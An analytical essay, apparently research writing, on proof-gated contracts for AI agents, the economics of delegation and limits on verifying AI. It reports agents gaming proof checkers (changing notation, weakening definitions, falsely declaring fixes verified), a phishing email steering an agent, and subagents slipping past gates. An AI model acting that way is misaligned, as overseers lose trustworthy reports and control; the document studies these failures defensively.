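"Active" means the contract is in force. In words, the call must be admissible in every situation that fits what the agent can see and in which nobody has yet broken the contract.

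The obligation covers all these situations because the agent does not know which one it is in. If a proof about one of them were enough, the agent could assume the most convenient one. Suppose a contract has a limit of 2,000 euros but does not show the exact fees, so the agent knows only that it has committed between 1,000 and 1,200. A booking for 900 would stay within the limit if the true figure were 1,000 but break it if the figure were 1,200, so the agent cannot prove the booking safe. It can find out the fees first, or choose something that costs at most 800.

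Without the requirement that at least one outcome exist, the Airlock would approve calls whose effects nobody had described. For example, if a booking tool's model has no outcomes for a stay on 31 February, then "every outcome satisfies C" is true because there are no outcomes to check. Contract writers can also use this requirement to restrict a tool. If the model of a payment tool has outcomes only when the work is complete, the agent must prove completion before it can collect the money.

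Prices and bookings can change while the agent is preparing a proof, so the Airlock runs a control step at regular intervals. Each step waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. The agent chooses a number n and proves that its call will still be admissible after up to n control steps. A larger n gives the agent more time but usually makes the proof harder.

1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes the part that the agent may see.
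2. The agent submits a tool, an input, the view it relied on, the allowance n and a proof.
3. The Airlock writes out the obligation and runs the proof checker on it, while control steps continue.
4. If the checker accepts the proof, at most n control steps have passed since that view and no other call has run in between, the Airlock performs the call once. If the checker rejects the proof, the agent gets an error message and can repair the proof or choose another action.
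5. The Airlock records the new state, runs a control step and starts again.

The Airlock writes the obligation in step 3 so that the agent, which supplies only the proof, cannot change the statement. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited a system for submitting Lean proofs by changing the notation, so that a valid proof established something trivial. The agents that verified the xv6 kernel also sometimes weakened definitions to make their proofs easier.

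### The travel contract

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Under the contract, the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate 300-euro deposit, the escrow. If the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted, it can have the Airlock pay the 300 euros to the agency without further approval from the family. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the deposit back.

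The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The price is well within the budget, but the hotel has no rating on record. Any state that contained this booking would break the rating constraint, so the obligation is false and the checker rejects the proof. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try to get a higher rating, but gets the same recorded 5.

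The Hotel Aurora gets a rating of 8, and the agent, which has committed no money so far, asks to book it for 900 euros. While the tool runs, the record may or may not include the booking, so committed spending is at most 900 euros. The rating is at least 7, and the passport stays where it is. Every possible outcome satisfies all three constraints, so the agent can prove the obligation, and the Airlock makes the booking.

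The agent can still book the other two nights at 500 euros each, for a total of 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with a fixed rule that caps each night at 600 euros. That rule also protects the budget, since three nights would cost at most 1,800, but it would have blocked the Aurora booking. They prove that no safe rule with the same models and the same view can allow a call whose obligation is false. The obligation is therefore the least restrictive safe test. This matters because the principal also loses money when a gate blocks good actions. In practice the gate will be somewhat stricter, because the agent must also find a proof.

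Later, an email that claims to be from the visa office asks the agent to send the passport to an unapproved address. The agent believes the email and tries to comply. The Airlock does not detect the trick, just as it did not detect the commission, but it blocks the transfer because the address is not approved.

### From the contract to the world

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, like the one for the buying program's spending limit. The contract starts in a state that satisfies C, and every control step and approved call leaves C satisfied.

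A second theorem covers the possible outcomes of a standard contract. It may never start because the agreed conditions are missing, settle after a proof of the goal, or terminate under the agreed conditions. If it has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

These results are about the contract's records, and extending them to the world requires more assumptions. The table lists all seven assumptions, with an invented example of each one failing in the travel contract.

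| Assumption | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements | A bug lets through a proof that 2,100 is less than 2,000 |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that can occur | One request produces two bookings, which the model omits |
| Control | The contract starts in a compliant state, and control steps keep it compliant | The control step begins the refund after day 30 |
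| Execution integrity | The Airlock follows its procedure and runs the call it checked | Someone changes 900 to 1,900 after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a valid description of the world | The record shows a room that the hotel has given away |
| Adequacy | Keeping the constraints is enough for the protection the parties want | The family meant the 2,000 euros to cover visa fees, but the contract counts only hotels |
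| Isolation | The agent affects the world only through approved calls | The agent has the family's card number and pays a hotel directly |

The first four assumptions together imply compliance with the contract. With fidelity and adequacy, they also imply safety in the world. Isolation lets the parties justify the other assumptions once for all agents, without studying any particular one. The paper comes with a Lean version of the definitions and proofs.

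Ciliberto and colleagues show how fidelity and adequacy work for payments. Before the Airlock sends a payment instruction, it enters the maximum charge in a ledger. For every instruction, then,

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount in the ledger.

The charges therefore add up to at most the ledger total, which the contract keeps within the budget. If the Airlock recorded spending only when receipts arrived, it could send two instructions for 1,100 euros each while the ledger still showed zero.

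The first inequality holds only if the payment provider enforces its limits. If it tolerates charges 5% over the limit, the ledger has to show 945 euros for a 900-euro booking. A hotel confirmation also depends on an outside party. The Airlock can check that the message came from the booking service, but the hotel may still give the room away. Mistakes like these in the environment model can defeat any proof, including one about a whole subagent.

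The guarantees also do little to ensure progress. An agent that does nothing for 30 days satisfies the travel contract, but the family gets its deposit back and does not get a trip. Ciliberto and colleagues say evaluations of their system should report completed tasks alongside violations and refusals, so that a gate that refuses everything does not look like a success. They have not run such an evaluation, which would also need to measure how often agents find their proofs in time and what the whole arrangement costs.

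They acknowledge other risks. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not that the dates match. They suggest AI systems could draft contracts and look for useless outcomes that meet every clause, so the parties can fix the contract before signing. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sees, even though every tool call has a proof. An enforceable contract can also harm outsiders, for example by making a threat more credible or helping sellers collude.

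Finding the proofs is probably less of a problem for ordinary purchases. Most obligations in the travel contract require only adding numbers and checking the records, which is much easier than proving a program correct. But no general procedure can decide every obligation someone might write, and some proofs will take too long to find to be useful.

### The appointed expert

The hotel rating comes from what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert. The family and the agency cannot write a formula for what makes a hotel suitable, so they agree to have a language model with a fixed prompt rate hotels from photos and reviews. Under the contract, its ratings count as true. A vision model or a human reviewer could also serve as the expert.

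With an expert, the contract can cover matters that nobody can formalise, but the proof no longer covers whether the hotel is good, which is what the family cares about. The agent proves only that the record contains a rating of at least 7, and the accuracy of that rating depends entirely on the model that produced it. In the travel contract, the proof still fully covers the budget arithmetic.

Recording each verdict stops the agent from resubmitting the same hotel until the expert approves it, but the agent can still try different hotels. Suppose the expert wrongly gives 5% of bad hotels a 7 or more. If its errors are independent, an agent that submits twenty bad hotels has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. An agent with a commission to earn has a reason to do this and book whichever bad hotel passes.

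Hotels can also write their descriptions to sway the model's verdict. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing the expert on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, fixing which evidence it receives, and limiting repeated attempts to get a favourable verdict. These measures are sensible, but they are monitoring in Jensen and Meckling's sense and do not make the verdicts correct.

The expert is another agent to which the parties have delegated a task, and they have no proof about it. Trusting the expert without proof may still be better than trusting the acting agent without proof, because the expert only answers one kind of question and the parties can test it before they rely on it. One tested expert can also serve many agents. This approach helps less when more of the task needs judgement. If a principal needs an expert's verdict on most of what a subagent does, the proofs will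 mainly show that the subagent got the right approvals.

### Proving plans and checking records

A gate can also check a whole plan at once. In the talk *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026), the computer scientist Erik Meijer describes a coding agent that deleted one of his files. He proposes that an agent write its plan as a program, with a proof that the plan is safe, and that a separate component run the program only after checking the proof.

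In the article's example, a plan reads a file and reports how many characters it contains. The proof that this plan deletes nothing has to cover every possible content of the file, because the agent has not read it yet. For a long task, the agent would have to work out in advance what it will do after every possible result. Under a Proof-Carrying Contract, the agent can wait for each result before choosing its next action. Both guarantees depend on the component that carries out the actions. If Meijer's interpreter secretly deletes a file whenever it reads one, the proof about the plan does not prevent that.

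*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) also uses Lean to check AI agents, but it verifies workflows, which are written procedures that divide a task into steps for a language model. It first checks the structure, for example that no step reads a variable before an earlier step could have produced it. It then gives each step conditions that must hold before and after it, and checks that the steps fit together. In one faulty workflow, a step was supposed to verify a software fix but had no access to the evidence from the step that made the fix.

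The proof that the steps fit together relies on an assumption, called *LLMExec*, that if a step's starting conditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its final conditions hold too. A principal worried about its subagents cannot assume this, because it doubts that the model will do what the step requires. Passing the check shows that the instructions are coherent, but the model may still follow them badly.

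Coherent instructions seem to help. Wang and colleagues had a language model write 40 workflows and compared three that passed the check with three that failed. With five language models and 50 hard programming problems, the workflows that passed solved 58.3% on average, compared with 43.5% for those that failed. On questions about AI research papers, the averages were 36.6% and 27.5%. With only six workflows per comparison, the size of the gap may depend heavily on which ones they picked. Even the workflows that passed left about 42% of the programming problems unsolved.

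The system also examines the record of each run to see whether the model met the conditions. Lean checks the exactly defined conditions, ordinary programs check some others, and a language model judges the rest. In one run, these checks found a step where the model had declared a software fix verified while tests were still failing. Wang and colleagues used the finding to improve the workflow, and the next attempt succeeded. This is useful when mistakes are reversible, as they usually are in a draft of a program, but it would do little for a family whose passport had already been sent to a stranger.

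### Client and contractor inside one AI

Ciliberto and colleagues write about separate parties, so applying their system to the parts of one AI extends their argument. Their closest case is a person delegating to their own assistant, where they drop the escrow. A single AI can drop more of the system. It owns the gate, so it does not need to convince another party that the gate is running the agreed software. It also writes the constraints alone, so there is no negotiation and no risk that another party adds a clause in its own favour.

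In a commercial contract, the client shifts the expense of finding proofs to the contractor and pays only for a cheap check. Inside one AI, both tasks use the same supply of computation, so a proof that takes the subagent an hour to find uses an hour of the AI's computing.

A gate also keeps some of the advantage Dai sees in mergers, where each AI needs to verify the merged AI only once. An AI can verify the checker, the gate and the tool models once, then use them for any number of subagents. It can replace a subagent with a better one without proving anything new. Two AIs that plan to merge could inspect the gate together beforehand, as client and contractor do. They would then know that the merged AI's subagents will respect the agreed limits, but not that the merged AI will pursue the agreed goals.

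Isolation may be harder inside one AI than between companies. A subagent might share memory, credentials or other resources with the principal, and it could use any of them to get around the gate. It could also get around the gate through its reports. If the buying program convinces the principal that a supplier is excellent, the principal may sign a large contract with that supplier using its own authority, which the subagent's gate does not restrict. The principal can reduce this risk by relying on the gate's log of every reading and every accepted request instead of the subagent's own account.

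Shared budgets cause another problem. Suppose two buying programs both read a balance of 1,000 from a shared budget, and each proves that an order for 800 is affordable. Placing both orders would overspend the budget by 600. Ciliberto and colleagues leave the case of several agents acting on shared resources to a second paper, but their existing rules suggest two remedies. The AI could give each program a separate budget of 500, but then neither could place the order for 800. Or it could send all requests through one gate, which performs one call at a time and refuses any request based on data read before the latest call. The gate would protect the budget, but with hundreds of subagents making frequent requests, most proofs would be out of date before the gate could use them.

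The earlier purchasing example gives a rough idea of when a gate is worth having. An audit cost 3 per purchase, and a proof of the whole subagent cost 600. Suppose the gate and its tool models cost 300 once, and each purchase then needs a proof that costs 0.5. The gate becomes cheaper than audits after 120 purchases and stays cheaper than the whole-subagent proof up to 600 purchases. If the AI replaces its buying program every month, it must pay another 600 each time for a new whole-subagent proof, but it can keep the same gate at no extra cost.

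But a gate that enforces only a budget does not stop the program from taking the first quote. Each purchase would then yield 12 − 0.5 = 11.5, and the AI would do better to buy the parts itself, which would yield 13. The constraints must therefore cover effort as well as harm. Since a state can include the history of the task, the earlier rule of taking the cheapest of five quotes could be added as a constraint. If this made the program do the full work, each purchase would yield 16.5, compared with 14 under audits. But the program could still satisfy the rule by asking five expensive suppliers.

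## The case that agency costs survive proof

A buying program that must collect five quotes can get them all from expensive suppliers without breaking the rule, and a better proof of the same rule would not prevent this. Sceptics base their economic argument on cases like this one. They can accept that every proof is correct, that the hardware works and that proofs take almost no resources to find, and still conclude that the principal loses something by delegating. A principal delegates because it doesn't want to make every choice itself, so it has to leave some choices open, and the proof does not govern how the subagent makes them.

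This argument comes mostly from the economics of contracts, where both parties are people or firms. Almost all of it has to be extended to apply inside a single AI.

### What the contract leaves out

Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what the agent should do and receive in every possible state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why such contracts are rare. One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer does not mean to pay for rotten peas, and neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop. People fail to imagine some events, decide that others are not worth writing terms for, and leave out facts that a court could not check.

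Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers leave gaps in reward functions, the numerical scores that AI systems learn to maximise, for much the same reasons that people leave gaps in contracts. They conclude that these gaps are routine and largely unavoidable.

A reward function gives every outcome a number, so a gap usually means a wrong number, which the AI then pursues. In a boat-racing game, for example, an OpenAI system circled targets to collect points and never finished the race. A specification, by contrast, only divides a program's possible runs into permitted and forbidden ones, so a gap permits more runs than the principal intended. The harm depends on what the subagent does with the extra freedom. If training has made the subagent lean towards one supplier, the gap may do as much harm as a wrong reward.

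The AI should stop adding clauses to its specification when the next one would take more effort than it saves. Suppose each clause takes 10 units of effort to write and review, and the four most useful ones would save 200, 60, 25 and 8 units. The AI should write three and accept the loss of 8, which is residual loss in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Making proofs easier does not change this, because the 10 units go into working out what the AI wants.

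Someone still has to decide the cases that a contract does not cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise the standard answer, from Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988). The owner of an asset has authority over whatever the contract leaves open, so ownership should go to the party whose decisions in those cases affect joint profit most. Sometimes the principal should sell the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the equivalent for an AI agent is to give it the principal's true objective instead of a narrow score.

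Under Dai's merger scheme, the merged AI has an explicit utility function and can copy it into every subagent. But a subagent that uses this function to choose between two bolts has to predict how each bolt affects everything else the function covers. That takes much of the principal's knowledge and computing power, when the purpose of delegating was to use a small program that needs little of either.

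The principal could instead keep the authority to decide cases the specification doesn't cover. The specification would require the subagent to refer every such case to the principal, and a proof could establish that it does. In the earlier purchasing example, faithful delegation yields 17 per purchase and a central decision costs 5. If the subagent refers a share q of its purchases, the average yield is 17 − 5q. Referring one purchase in ten therefore lowers the average yield by only 0.5. Delegation stops being worthwhile at q = 0.8, when the yield falls to the 13 that the AI gets by buying for itself.

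Referral works well for gaps that the subagent can recognise, but less well for gaps it can't, as in an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from earlier work on AI safety. A robot that has learned to carry boxes across a room finds a vase in its path. If nothing in its instructions represents vases, it has no reason to refer the decision. A human mover walks around the vase, because law and custom add unwritten terms to every contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need to draw on such outside norms. A proof checker can apply these norms only after someone has formalised them.

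### Work that nobody measures

A contract can also do damage by covering one part of a job too well. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the principal can measure, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their best-known example is a school that pays teachers for their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

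In the simplest version, the agent gives attention t₁ to the measured part and t₂ to the unmeasured part, at a private cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. Pay rises by α₁ for each unit of attention to the first part and by α₂ for each unit to the second. An agent will work on both parts only if the last unit of attention earns the same in each:

α₁ = C′(t₁ + t₂) = α₂.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work willingly and don't much mind how they divide it. If the principal can measure only one part of the work, she can't tie pay to the other part. Any pay tied to the measured part then moves all the agent's attention to it, so an agent who is to do both parts must have no incentive pay for either. They conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the principal has good measures of some of the work.

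A subagent has no wage, so α₁ is zero from the start. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent who shares the principal's objective achieves the best possible result with no incentive pay. A subagent that fully shared the AI's objective would therefore have no multitask problem. The harder case is a subagent that has different objectives but must satisfy a proved constraint.

A constraint distorts less than a bonus, because it sets a minimum and gives the subagent no reason to go beyond it. But some distortion remains if computation is scarce. Suppose the buying program has ten units of computation per purchase. Each quote takes one unit, and the program spends the rest on checking whether the supplier is reliable. A rule requiring five quotes leaves five units for checking. Quotes are easy to count, so the AI might raise the requirement to nine, which leaves one unit. The program would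 then be proven to meet a stricter rule, but it would probably buy worse parts.

Training can also reintroduce the bonus. If developers reward a subagent whenever its proofs pass, the checker's acceptance plays the role of α₁, and nothing rewards the rest of the job. Ye and colleagues saw agents replace efficient algorithms with slower ones that were easier to verify. This fits the model but doesn't show that training rewards were the cause.

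Defenders of proof can find support in the same paper. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives" and argue that employers rely on constraints when performance is hard to assess. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working hours. Formal proof suits bans well. For instance, an AI could prove that its buying program never contacts anyone except suppliers.

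But bans can also rule out valuable work. In the model, an employer may forbid a valuable activity because employees would spend too long on it, while permitting a less valuable one that tempts them less. The harder the main job is to measure, the more activities the employer should forbid. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to this problem. A subagent proved to obey many bans would probably be rigid in the same way, and its missed opportunities would add to the residual loss without appearing in any log.

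Dividing the work differently may help more. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong incentives for the first kind cannot draw attention from the second. An AI can do this more easily than a firm because it can start new programs at any time. One program could collect quotes under a tight specification, and a copy of the AI could judge the suppliers. The work cannot be divided this way when both parts belong to a single act, as speed and care often do.

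### Two hotels that both pass

An agent can prove that a plan meets the user's limits even when it has passed over a better one. In an invented example based on the earlier travel contract, a family sets a budget of 2,000 euros and a minimum hotel rating of 7. The agent finds two plans, one costing 1,500 euros with a hotel rated 9 and the other costing 1,900 euros with a hotel rated 7. It can prove that either plan complies. If the second hotel pays a commission, the agent books it, and the family spends 400 euros more on a worse hotel.

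The family could try to demand the best plan. If V is the value of a plan to the family and Ω is the set of available plans, the clause would be:

V(chosen plan) ≥ V(p) for every plan p in Ω.

To check a proof of this, the family needs to know Ω, but only the agent knows it, because finding it was the agent's job. A gate that logs every search partly helps, because the agent can then prove that it chose the best plan in the log. But the agent still decides where to search, so it can avoid looking up hotels that pay no commission. If all the hotels are in one public catalogue, the contract can solve this problem by requiring a search of the whole catalogue. No such catalogue exists for prices that depend on negotiation or for designs that nobody has drawn yet.

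Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, analyse this situation for a principal who can permit or forbid projects but cannot pay the agent for good choices. The principal can verify the project the agent chooses but does not know the alternatives. They show that the best rule forbids some projects that would benefit the principal, because the agent may have a better one.

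Suppose the cheaper plan is worth 1,000 to the family after its cost, the more expensive one is worth 400, and taking no trip is worth 0. The more expensive plan is always available, and the cheaper one is available 60% of the time. The agent takes the more expensive plan whenever the rules allow it.

| Rule | What the agent books | Average value to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum rating of 7 | The dearer plan every time | 400 |
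| Minimum rating of 8 | The cheaper plan 60% of the time, otherwise nothing | 600 |
| The family sees every option | The cheaper plan 60% of the time, otherwise the dearer one | 760 |

The stricter rule is better, but it still leaves the family 160 worse off on average than full information would. Every booking under either rule comes with a valid proof.

But Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) show in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* that such losses have a limit. In their main model, the agent examines n options and proposes one, and the principal accepts it only if its value to the principal reaches a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, the principal gets, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining n options itself, however much the agent's interests conflict with the principal's.

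The proof uses an older result about a gambler who sees a series of offers and must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. With the right threshold, the gambler can expect at least half of what a prophet who knew all the offers would get. In delegation, the agent's preferences act like the order of the offers. They determine which acceptable option the principal receives, but every acceptable option meets the threshold.

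To set the threshold, the principal needs to know n and how the options' values tend to vary, but not what the agent wants. Formal proof can help, because it is quite feasible to prove that a program examines n suppliers. The threshold then limits the damage from choices that the specification leaves open.

But half can be less than the AI would get without delegating. In the purchasing example, a proper search is worth 18 on average, so the threshold guarantees 9, or 8 after subtracting 1 for the subagent's computation. The AI gets 13 by buying for itself. Delegation might do far better than its guarantee, but the AI would have to trust that it will. The result also assumes that the agent prefers an accepted proposal to none, which may not hold for a subagent that prefers the purchase to fail.

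Competition can reduce the loss further. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) surveys models in which several agents each propose an option and only the winner gains anything. If the agents draw on similar sets of options, the principal's share of the full value can approach 100% as the number of agents grows. An AI could easily run a hundred buying programs, but copies of one program would all favour the same supplier, and subagents that do not care about winning would not really compete.

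### Costs without a conflict of interest

Dai's case for very large AI organisations relies on shared values, which let parts of an AI trust the information they get from each other. One objection is that sharing information takes time and effort even when every part is honest. Loyal employees can still work at cross purposes because their company's plans are too large and complicated for any of them to understand. A formally verified purchasing program may likewise order components for a product that the factory dropped an hour ago.

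A defender of Dai's view can reply that the AI should organise itself into divisions that run much like separate companies. The centre would step in only when coordination is clearly worthwhile, and the divisions could charge each other efficient prices instead of the highest prices they could get. This arrangement would reduce how much any one part has to know, but it might also shelter weak divisions from competition, since the others could cover their losses. The centre could close a loss-making division, but first it would have to work out how much that division helps the others, which takes the kind of knowledge that was already scarce.

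The reply also works better for copies of one AI than for specialised programs. A program built for a single task does not share the AI's whole objective, so conflicts of interest can return. That favours delegating to copies, although they cost more to run.

Distance forces even a unified AI to delegate. A signal takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, and between about 6 and 44 minutes to reach Mars and return. Inside a processor that runs at three billion cycles a second, light travels only 10 centimetres per cycle. Distant parts therefore have to make some decisions alone, but delay by itself does not make their goals diverge. A well-designed AI could align its parts far better than any human society aligns its members.

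Even with verified code, distant parts of the AI will sometimes act on old information, a problem that proof isn't meant to solve. The resulting loss would also occur if the AI replaced those parts with perfect copies of itself, so it seems more accurate to attribute it to the AI's size than to call it an agency cost.

An AI that proves every part is loyal before using it may lose to a rival AI that accepts parts that are good enough. This worry has weakened as proofs have become easier to produce, but it still applies to programs that the AI needs at short notice.

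### The price of inspection

A principal that knows its specification has gaps may want to inspect some of the work. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues model a client who pays an AI service to write code. The service can use a strong, expensive model or a weak, cheap one, and the client cannot see which. Compiling the code gives the client a rough idea of its quality almost for free. To get a better idea, the client has to pay a skilled programmer to inspect the code.

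In one of their examples, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. An inspection costs 1, and the free signal carries no information. The two parties could gain 1 by cooperating. But the agent works only if the principal inspects the result and pays 1 for good work, so the inspection uses up the whole gain and the principal is left with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

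Random inspection seems to solve the problem. Suppose the principal inspects with probability p, pays 1/p if it finds good work, and pays nothing otherwise. The agent's expected pay is p × 1/p = 1, which just covers its effort, and the principal keeps 2 − 1 − p = 1 − p.

| Chance of inspection | Payment for good work | What the principal keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 |
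| 1% | 100 | 0.99 |

The principal can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more, but if it never inspects, the agent stops working. So every contract can be improved, and the game has no Stackelberg equilibrium, which would require a best plan for the party that commits first. Garbuz and colleagues prove that this happens whenever inspection costs money and the principal could not do equally well without it.

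Nobody can really promise enormous payments with tiny probabilities. Two restrictions address this, and each makes a best contract possible again. Under the first, the principal cannot commit to an inspection probability in advance. Under the second, it cannot pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. In the example, the second restriction means that the principal must also pay at least 1/p when it does not inspect. Its total cost is then 1/p + p, which is lowest at p = 1, so it inspects every time and gains nothing from the option to inspect at random. In another example, with three possible actions, random inspection helps under both restrictions, but it lowers the total cost only from 6.6 to about 6.3 or 6.4.

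A working subagent cannot receive a payment of 100 in any ordinary sense, so the AI cannot use rare inspections with huge rewards. Developers might be able to use them in training, where a reward is only a number, by checking one run in a hundred and multiplying its score by 100. The average score would stay the same, but the variance of scores for consistently good work would rise from 0 to 99, and training would probably need many more runs.

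Proof avoids these difficulties wherever it applies. If the AI can prove that a subagent uses the strong model, it doesn't need to inspect the code. It still has to inspect for qualities that no clause captures, such as whether a supplier is pleasant to deal with. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that when a principal delegates a choice and has to pay for such inspection to verify what an option is worth, no rule can guarantee the principal a fixed fraction of what it would get with full information. Some rules do come within a fixed factor of the best that any rule can do.

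### How large the remaining loss might be

None of these arguments shows that the surviving costs are large. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that such costs should usually be modest. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that machine learning will make easily measured goals much easier to pursue while goals that are harder to measure fall behind, until people lose control of their institutions. This resembles the problem with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, but across a whole society.

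Hanson replies that losses from delegation probably grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work delegated. Doubling the work would roughly double both the losses and the agency rents, which are the extra gains agents make because others cannot see all they know and do. He finds nothing in the literature to suggest that cleverer agents are worse for their principals. Economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses in them still tend to be limited. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch is probably better off with capable ministers than with stupid ones.

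That literature may not transfer well to AI. Its models rarely include an agent much more capable than its principal. Nearly all of them also assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, which limits what they can show about the danger of actions the principal never imagined. Small changes in a model can also reverse its conclusions. Christiano's fear does not require unusually high rents, because agents that collect ordinary rents for long enough could become very powerful.

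Some of these objections are weaker inside one AI. The principal will often be more capable than its subagents, and it enforces its rules through code rather than courts. It can stop rents from accumulating, for example by proving that a subagent cannot keep unused computing time or by deleting the subagent after each task. But the principal could still overlook an action that a specialised subagent discovers, since it may have built that subagent to find things the principal would not find itself.

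If Hanson's rule of thumb holds, the agency costs that survive proof do little to discourage mergers. Suppose two AIs each lose 4 units a year to their subagents. A merged AI that does the work of both would lose 8, the same total as before. The merger would add agency costs if the merged AI needed extra layers of delegation, which Hanson's rule does not cover.

Even then, proof could make merging the better choice by removing only part of the cost. In the earlier merger example, an added agency cost of 8 a year made trading better over twenty years. The break-even point was 7.5, so if proof reduced the cost to 7, merging would be better, although most of the cost would remain.

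AIs' ability to coordinate will probably also improve gradually, and it may not rise automatically with their intelligence. Mergers might then begin with narrow, easily specified tasks and spread as proofs cover more of the work. People would have time to notice the growing concentration and respond, although gradual progress could still end with many AIs acting as one.

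## What Rice's theorem and related results rule out

The economic argument assumes that the principal can get any proof it wants. The mathematical objection is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program behaves well. Several recent papers conclude from this that nobody can verify an advanced AI. If they are right, an AI could not verify its more capable subagents either. The theorems behind these papers are correct, but they rule out less than some of the papers claim.

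### From halting to good behaviour

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program halts. Suppose some program H could do this. Then a program D could take the text of any program as input and use H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

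Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost everything a program might do. Let P be a set of partial computable functions, meaning functions that some program computes, possibly without returning an answer for every input. Then:

if P contains at least one of these functions but not all of them, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes is in P.

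Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties, which depend on what a program does and not on how its code is written. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a semantic property, and an algorithm can easily check it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the standard proof. Suppose the function that never answers is outside P, and choose a function q inside P. For any program M and input w, write a new program that runs M on w and then computes q. The new program computes q if M halts on w, and otherwise never answers. A test for membership of P would therefore determine whether M halts on w. If the function that never answers is inside P, the same argument works with a q outside P.

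A variation on this proof produces a subagent that always responds. Take any M and w, and build a buying program B. When the nth batch of quotes arrives, B runs M on w for n steps. If M has not halted by then, B buys sensibly and stays within its spending limit. If M has halted, B places an order for twice the limit. So

B never overspends if and only if M never halts on w.

A test that judged every buying program correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

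### What a principal can still prove

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, always gives an answer and is always right. A principal does not need such a procedure because it chooses which programs to run. It needs one good program for each task and a proof about that program, such as the short induction that established the spending limit. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions. He accepts, however, that such results describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

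However, some good subagents have no proof that they stay within their limits. If every buying program that stays within its limit had such a proof in some sound system, the principal could run two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a sequence of quotes that makes the program overspend. One search would eventually succeed, so the principal would have a test that is always right. The construction of B shows that no such test exists.

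For example, a buying program might search for a proof of 0 = 1 in the principal's own proof system when idle, and overspend if it finds one. If the system is consistent, the program never overspends. But a proof of this within the system would also prove the system consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic has no such proof. A principal who requires a proof in that system therefore has to reject the program, even though it never overspends.

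The principal loses nothing by rejecting this program, since deleting the pointless search leaves an equally useful program with an easy proof. Rice's theorem implies that the principal will reject some good programs, but it doesn't show that any of them are worth having.

### What each restriction costs

The simplest policy is to accept only subagents that come with a proof. In the earlier purchasing example, an audit costs 3 per purchase. If the AI lacks a proof for a share r of its purchases and audits those, it loses an average of 3r per purchase. In Yao's experiment, the best set-up left 5% of the Lean specifications unproved. At that rate, the loss would be 0.15. If half of the subagents lacked proofs, the loss would be 1.5.

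This loss is an agency cost even when all the rejected subagents are good, because the AI pays for audits it would not need if it knew they were good. Where audits are impossible, the AI does the work itself and loses 4 per purchase, which is the cost of refusing to delegate. In practice, most rejections will probably happen because a search ended too early, as with the arithmetic tasks that GPT-5.4 solved only after its twentieth call.

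The principal could also require a language in which every program halts, such as one that allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. A buying program must run for as long as the factory does, but its programmer can write each response in the restricted language and put a simple loop around it.

Every such language leaves out some programs that do always halt. Suppose p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on is a computable list of all the language's programs that turn one whole number into another. Define

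f(n) = pₙ(n) + 1.

An ordinary program can compute f and always return an answer. But f differs from p₁ on the input 1, from p₂ on the input 2, and so on, so no program in the language computes it. In particular, the language cannot express an interpreter that runs all of its own programs. This limit probably matters little for a subagent that compares quotes, but it matters for one that has to run code it has just written.

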